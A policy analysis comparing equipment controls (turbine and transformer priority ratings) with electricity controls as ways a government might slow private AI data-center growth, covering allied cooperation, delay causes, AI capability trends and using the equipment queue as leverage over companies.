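### Why allies might join, and why they might refuse

A joint international project could draw on more factories, so each country's other customers would lose less. If the partners contributed turbines in proportion to their output, Germany would provide about six of the 15, the United States six or seven, and Japan two. The partners could also refuse to equip private campuses in one another's territory, so that companies couldn't avoid one partner's restrictions by turning to another.

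The United States can offer priority ratings in return. Its regulations allow foreign governments and international organizations to request them for military programs and critical infrastructure. If one of the campuses were in Japan, the Japanese government could request a rating on an American-made turbine or transformer for it, subject to the usual national-defense finding.

The public project might not need compulsion abroad at all. Assuming that turbines cost $1,000 per kilowatt, a 20% premium on 5.25 GW would come to about $1 billion:

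5.25 million kW × $1,000 × 20% = $1.05 billion

Running 5 GW of data centers costs about $42.5 billion a year on Epoch AI's figures, so the premium would be about 2.5% of one year's cost. The project could pay manufacturers that premium for earlier slots. But private AI builders could do the same, so buying slots would help the project grow but would do little to hold back its competitors.

Host governments would have several reasons to refuse a request to do more than that. Six large turbines are about a sixth of what Siemens Energy makes in a year, and Germany wants new gas plants to replace coal. Manufacturers would lose some of their best-paying customers and their reputation for keeping contracts. Governments might also hesitate to strengthen an AI project that the US government would dominate, especially one meant to outgrow their own companies.

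Allies have put themselves first in past shortages. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany angered its neighbors by banning mask exports, and the United States used the Defense Production Act to block exports of protective equipment, according to a brief by the Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank. Partners asked to give up turbines would remember that the US had used the same law to keep supplies from them.

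A government would be most likely to agree to joint control of turbines if it already had a real share in the project. Countries willing to accept Forethought's proposed ban on frontier training outside the project would probably accept joint control too, but they would then need it mainly to catch builders who broke the ban.

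## Controlling equipment compared with controlling electricity

Controlling every turbine and transformer factory would let a government limit the future growth of data centers, but not slow those already running. Controlling electricity allows both, because a government can refuse to connect a new campus and can cut or cap the supply to a running one.

### How the two methods differ

| | Electricity control | Equipment control |
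|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, for a running campus | Years |
| Precision | One campus at a time | One turbine model or group of buyers |
| Reversibility | Power can return within hours | A lost slot can take years to replace |
| Harm to others | People who use the campus's services | Utilities, factories and foreign buyers |
| Visibility | Obvious at once | Low for a rating, high for an allocation order |
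| Ways to evade it | On-site generation, moving abroad | Substitutes, stockpiles, resale, buying through a utility |

Goldman Sachs's forecast for US data centers, 66 GW in 2027 and growth of 17.5 GW a year, gives a sense of the difference in speed. Suppose that growth continues and that a government, by diverting equipment due in 2029, halves it from the start of 2030. At the end of 2030, the total would be about 7% lower than without controls:

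- No controls: 66 + (3 × 17.5) = 118.5 GW
- Growth halved in 2030: 118.5 − 8.75 = 109.75 GW

Ordering every data center to use 7% less electricity would achieve the same reduction within a day. The reduction from equipment control would reach 17% by the end of 2032, so its effect grows the longer it lasts. These figures include data centers that do no AI work.

A government can reverse a cut in electricity more easily than a delay in equipment. When power returns to a campus, its operator can resume a training run from the last saved copy. A builder whose turbine slot moves from 2029 to 2031 can't recover those two years, even if a new president repeals the rule the next day. Equipment control is therefore a poor emergency measure, but its effects are harder for a later president to undo.

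Cutting a campus's power would leave more electricity for other users, but it would stop everything that runs there, which might include payroll software or hospital records. A utility can't tell from its meter whether a campus is training AI or doing other computing, so a government that wanted to restrict only training would need inspectors or the company's own records. Controlling equipment doesn't interrupt services people already use, but it can delay a power station that a utility's customers need.

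The best argument for controlling equipment is that it would reach off-grid campuses, which a rule about grid electricity wouldn't. But most builders' generating equipment runs on natural gas, and a large gas plant needs a pipeline. Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that switched from turbines to fuel cells, still has no gas. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how the state's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land in March 2026. Federal regulators opened a full review in May. Restricting gas supply would limit piston engines and fuel cells as well as turbines, so it would leave builders fewer substitutes than restricting turbines alone.

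### Four kinds of campus

| Campus | Electricity control | Equipment control |
|---|---|---|
| Already running | Can cut its power within hours | Almost no effect |
| Under construction, equipment delivered | Can refuse or limit its connection | Too late |
| Planned around a 2029 turbine slot | Can deter lenders now or block operation later | Can delay the turbine |
| Buys all its power from a utility | Can limit its supply through the utility | Works only if the utility needs new equipment |

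Once a data center campus is running, equipment controls could affect it only through spare parts. Operators of gas turbines typically replace hot-section parts after about 25,000 hours, or nearly three years of continuous use. An allocation order that covered spare blades could eventually force an off-grid plant to shut down, but cutting off its gas would be quicker.

A running campus can also increase its computing without any new power equipment. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports a suggestion from the research firm BloombergNEF that companies replace older chips in existing data centers with Nvidia's latest models. Assume, for illustration, that new chips do 40% more computing per watt each year. A campus that replaced three-year-old chips would then have 2.7 times as much computing on the same power:

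1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 2.7

A government could offset that gain by cutting the campus's power, but it couldn't do so by withholding turbines from somebody else's campus.

Once the builder of a campus under construction has its turbines and transformers, the government usually can't use a rated order to take them back. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the largest cloud companies now order transformers and switchgear well before they start putting up buildings. Equipment control therefore comes too late for many campuses due to open in the next two years. A state regulator could still tell the local utility not to connect them.

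Equipment control works best on a campus with a 2029 turbine slot, provided the government can tell what the turbine is for. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it agreed to sell their power to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). An official who checked the order when Chevron placed it would have seen that the buyer was an oil company and found no link to a data center. The government would therefore have to check again when the owner signed a power contract and when the turbine was ready to ship.

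Losing a slot could hurt a developer long before 2029. Bryant describes a $44.6 billion contract under which the London startup Nscale will supply computing to Anthropic. The contract offers Nscale little relief for supply-chain delays, and Anthropic may be able to leave without paying if Nscale misses its delivery dates. A developer in that position could lose its customer, and then its lenders, as soon as a turbine maker announced a delay. An electricity rule could also have early effects, because lenders would stop financing new private AI campuses now if a government convincingly announced that it would refuse them power in 2029.

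When a data center campus buys power from a utility, equipment control affects the builder only if the utility needs new turbines or transformers. Some utilities have spare capacity if their large customers accept occasional power cuts. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has asked federal officials to encourage that arrangement. He says OpenAI designs its data centers to use less power when demand peaks. He recommends the Texas approach, which lets a large customer connect before the utility finishes upgrading its lines if the customer agrees to draw less power when the grid nears its limits.

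A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, makes cuts in power use during grid shortages a condition of large new connections. A data center on these terms needs less new grid equipment, so withholding equipment has less effect on it. Its operator has also installed the controls that a government would need to ration its power. However, the current terms are meant for grid shortages, and a government would probably need a new law to use them to slow AI.

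### What is delaying data centers now

A campus opens when the last thing it needs is ready:

opening date = the latest of (power equipment, grid connection, permits, buildings, chips)

The most widely repeated estimate of delays comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm that tracks 777 announced data centers of more than 50 MW. It compares their promised opening dates with construction data, permits and grid-connection timelines. In March 2026 it counted at least 16 GW of capacity due to open worldwide that year, of which only about 5 GW was under construction. It predicted that 30–50% of that capacity would be late, compared with 26% in 2025.

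TechSpot attributes the predicted delays mainly to shortages of electrical equipment and power. Sightline's count is weak evidence for that explanation. Latitude Media reports that a quarter of the roughly 140 projects due in 2026 hadn't disclosed how they would get power, and a developer without a power plan probably hasn't been waiting for a particular transformer.

Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the estimate itself. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, checks each site against local filings and satellite images, and it found more than 5 GW under construction by the two largest cloud companies alone. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity that cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for campuses that developers build and lease to others changed by less than 5%. Most of the canceled projects had never ordered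 equipment. SemiAnalysis sells this data, which gives it a commercial reason to criticize a rival, but images of building sites are better evidence of progress than press releases.

In another count, Goldman Sachs found 86 projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition (Mills 2026, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*). But a count of projects gives a small speculative site the same weight as a gigawatt campus, and SemiAnalysis finds that opposition mostly stops projects at the planning stage. Counting moratorium bills also doesn't show how much capacity they would affect. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to pause construction. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, but the state had less than 5 MW of planned data centers.

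Delays at individual data centers show how several causes combine. The developer DataOne promised to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months. One of its executives said late suppliers added two months. Installing and testing the cooling and electrical systems then took much longer than planned, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that delivery took 10 to 11 months in all. Late equipment therefore explains about a third of the delay. At a Texas campus, the developer Core Scientific blamed delays on permits, bad weather and a redesign to fit new Nvidia chips.

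The evidence on the other possible causes is more general:

- **Grid connection.** Power plants typically take about five years from applying for a connection to selling electricity, according to Goldman Sachs. In several metropolitan areas, SemiAnalysis puts the wait for a data center's own connection at seven to ten years.
- **Chips.** Morgan Stanley compared the power available to US data centers with the power needed to run the chips it expects companies to sell. Bryant reports that it found a shortfall of about a third through 2028. On that forecast, companies will have more chips than places to plug them in.
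- **Labor.** Lehane estimates that OpenAI's own building plans will require 20% of the country's existing workers in trades such as electrical work over five years. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, also lists labor alongside equipment as a threat to projects that big technology companies support.
- **Finance.** Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to borrow $420 billion in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026. Higher borrowing costs and more cautious lenders could stop some developers before they order anything.

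Equipment is one of several tight limits on when a data center can open, and for a grid-fed campus it is often not the tightest. If the grid connection takes five years and the transformer takes 29 months, the government could delay the transformer by two years without moving the opening date. An off-grid campus that has its land, permits and gas supply in place and is waiting only for a turbine is much more exposed, because each month of delay to the turbine delays the opening by a month.

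Equipment probably matters more to the industry's total growth than the project counts suggest. SemiAnalysis counts more than 1,000 GW of large new loads that developers have asked to connect to the US grid, and when a developer abandons an order, the manufacturer gives the slot to the next buyer. A county that blocks a campus therefore frees a turbine for a campus elsewhere, whereas a government that takes the turbine leaves one fewer for all the remaining projects.

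### How far AI could advance before the controls took effect

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. The next table extends that trend over the time a government might wait for equipment control to slow a campus.

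| Wait | Doublings | Growth | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times | 270 hours |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times | 2,700 hours |
| 3 years | 10 | 1,000 times | 27,600 hours |

A government that diverted a turbine due in 2029 would wait about three years for any effect on computing. By then, if the trend in task length continued, models could complete tasks that take a person almost 14 years of full-time work.

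The last row extrapolates far beyond any task METR has tested. The doubling time seems reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Even a doubling time 10% longer would multiply the horizon by about 545 in three years. The horizon at any one date is less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift it by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is only about four months of progress at METR's rate.

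Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models are weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked some models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

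Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does at work. Using a stricter standard of 80% success, he finds that extrapolations from METR's data are 33 times the time horizon OpenAI reports from internal use, and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. He also finds that the horizon in real work is growing more slowly, so the lag could lengthen. If he is right, a government has more time than the table suggests, but equipment control would still take years to take effect.

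The length of the wait matters most if AI can keep improving without many more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI has roughly doubled the speed of some AI research without hitting a limit on computing power. He still thinks one could appear later, especially if the best new methods work only at a larger scale. Slowing the construction of campuses would be a real check if progress depends on building ever-larger ones. But if companies can make most of the progress on chips they already have, a government would have to restrict the computing at running campuses, which it can do with electricity controls but not with turbine orders.

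For a government that wants to slow private AI before 2029, controlling electricity is clearly better than controlling equipment. Equipment control could add something in the 2030s, mainly by limiting new off-grid campuses that can't get enough engines or fuel cells, but restricting gas supplies might work better even for those campuses. The premise that equipment control would work better than electricity control is therefore the weakest of the five, unless the government particularly values the ability to act without an obvious cut in service.

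### Governments may favor private data centers

A government might also use these powers to help the companies it was supposed to restrain. AI companies have been asking for federal help with grid equipment since 2025, and current US policy is mostly to expand the power supply for everyone, including data centers.

In a letter to the White House science office on October 27, 2025, Lehane asked for a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year. The United States had added 51 GW in 2024, compared with China's 429 GW. His requests concerning equipment included:

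- extending a tax credit for chip factories to transformers, the steel in them, AI servers and data centers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gives the rate as 35%.
- grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, partly through Title III of the Defense Production Act. Lehane said direct funding could help cut waits for transformers and switchgear from years to months.
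- a strategic reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials.

He did not ask for priority ratings. More factories would help OpenAI's competitors and the utilities as well as OpenAI, so these requests are less one-sided than a request for a place at the front of the queue.

Federal agencies have since moved in the same direction. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (2026) lists 31 grid-improvement projects that the department plans to help fund. *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the department is turning to Defense Production Act money as an older infrastructure grant runs out.

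Giving priority ratings to private campuses' gas plants too could cancel the effect of the public project's ratings. In the earlier example, a maker ships 20 GW of turbines a year, including 6 GW for private AI builders. If the government rated both their orders and 5 GW for the public project, private builders would still receive all 6 GW. Utilities and other buyers would bear the whole shortage, sharing 9 GW instead of 14 GW.

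AI companies face some political opposition. The Senate Banking Committee posted a letter that describes OpenAI's tax request as an attempt to repurpose a semiconductor credit to subsidize its data centers. Local opposition is also strong. According to a count by the research group Data Center Watch, cited by Latitude Media, communities delayed or blocked more projects in one quarter of 2025 than in the previous two years combined.

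People who object to a data center often worry about electricity bills, water or noise, and have little reason to care who gets a turbine in 2029. A politician could more easily win their support by limiting how much power data centers take from the grid than by allocating turbines.

### Using the queue as a threat

A law that allows officials to move an order forward leaves open whose order they move. The current government uses its ratings and procedures for power companies, but a later one could use them for a public project. It could also use them to bargain. A threat can change a company's plans immediately, so the government wouldn't have to wait the long time that equipment control takes to work.

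Suppose a government threatens to delay a one-gigawatt campus by a year, and the company sees a one-in-four chance that it will follow through. A company that rents out computing keeps about $2.5 billion a year per gigawatt after costs, so the threat represents an expected loss of about $0.6 billion:

0.25 × $2.5 billion ≈ $0.6 billion

SemiAnalysis's upper estimate is that a company could earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt from its own models. Such a company would keep about $91.5 billion of that, and its expected loss would be about $23 billion, so it would have good reason to accept inspections or a limit on training instead. The threat is therefore strongest against the companies that a public AI project would most want to hold back.

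Threatening to cut off a company's electricity would put more at stake, but the company might doubt that any government would shut down a service with millions of users. Withholding turbines would harm fewer people at first, and the threat is easier to believe. However, it is also easier to challenge in court, because the rules tie ratings and allocation to defense and energy needs.

Offering companies help with conditions attached would be legally safer than threatening them with harm. The Institute for Progress has proposed exchanging turbines for better security, and a government could add a condition on how much computing a company uses to train frontier models. Companies that refused would stay in the ordinary queue, behind those that agreed, and officials wouldn't have to declare private AI a danger. But the companies that agreed would get power sooner, so private AI as a whole would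 grow faster unless the conditions were strict.

Either kind of bargain weakens as companies find other equipment. A builder that felt threatened could order piston engines or stockpile transformers, and would then have less to lose. It could also wait for the government to change. A company threatened in 2027 with losing a turbine due in late 2029 would know that a new presidential term begins that January.
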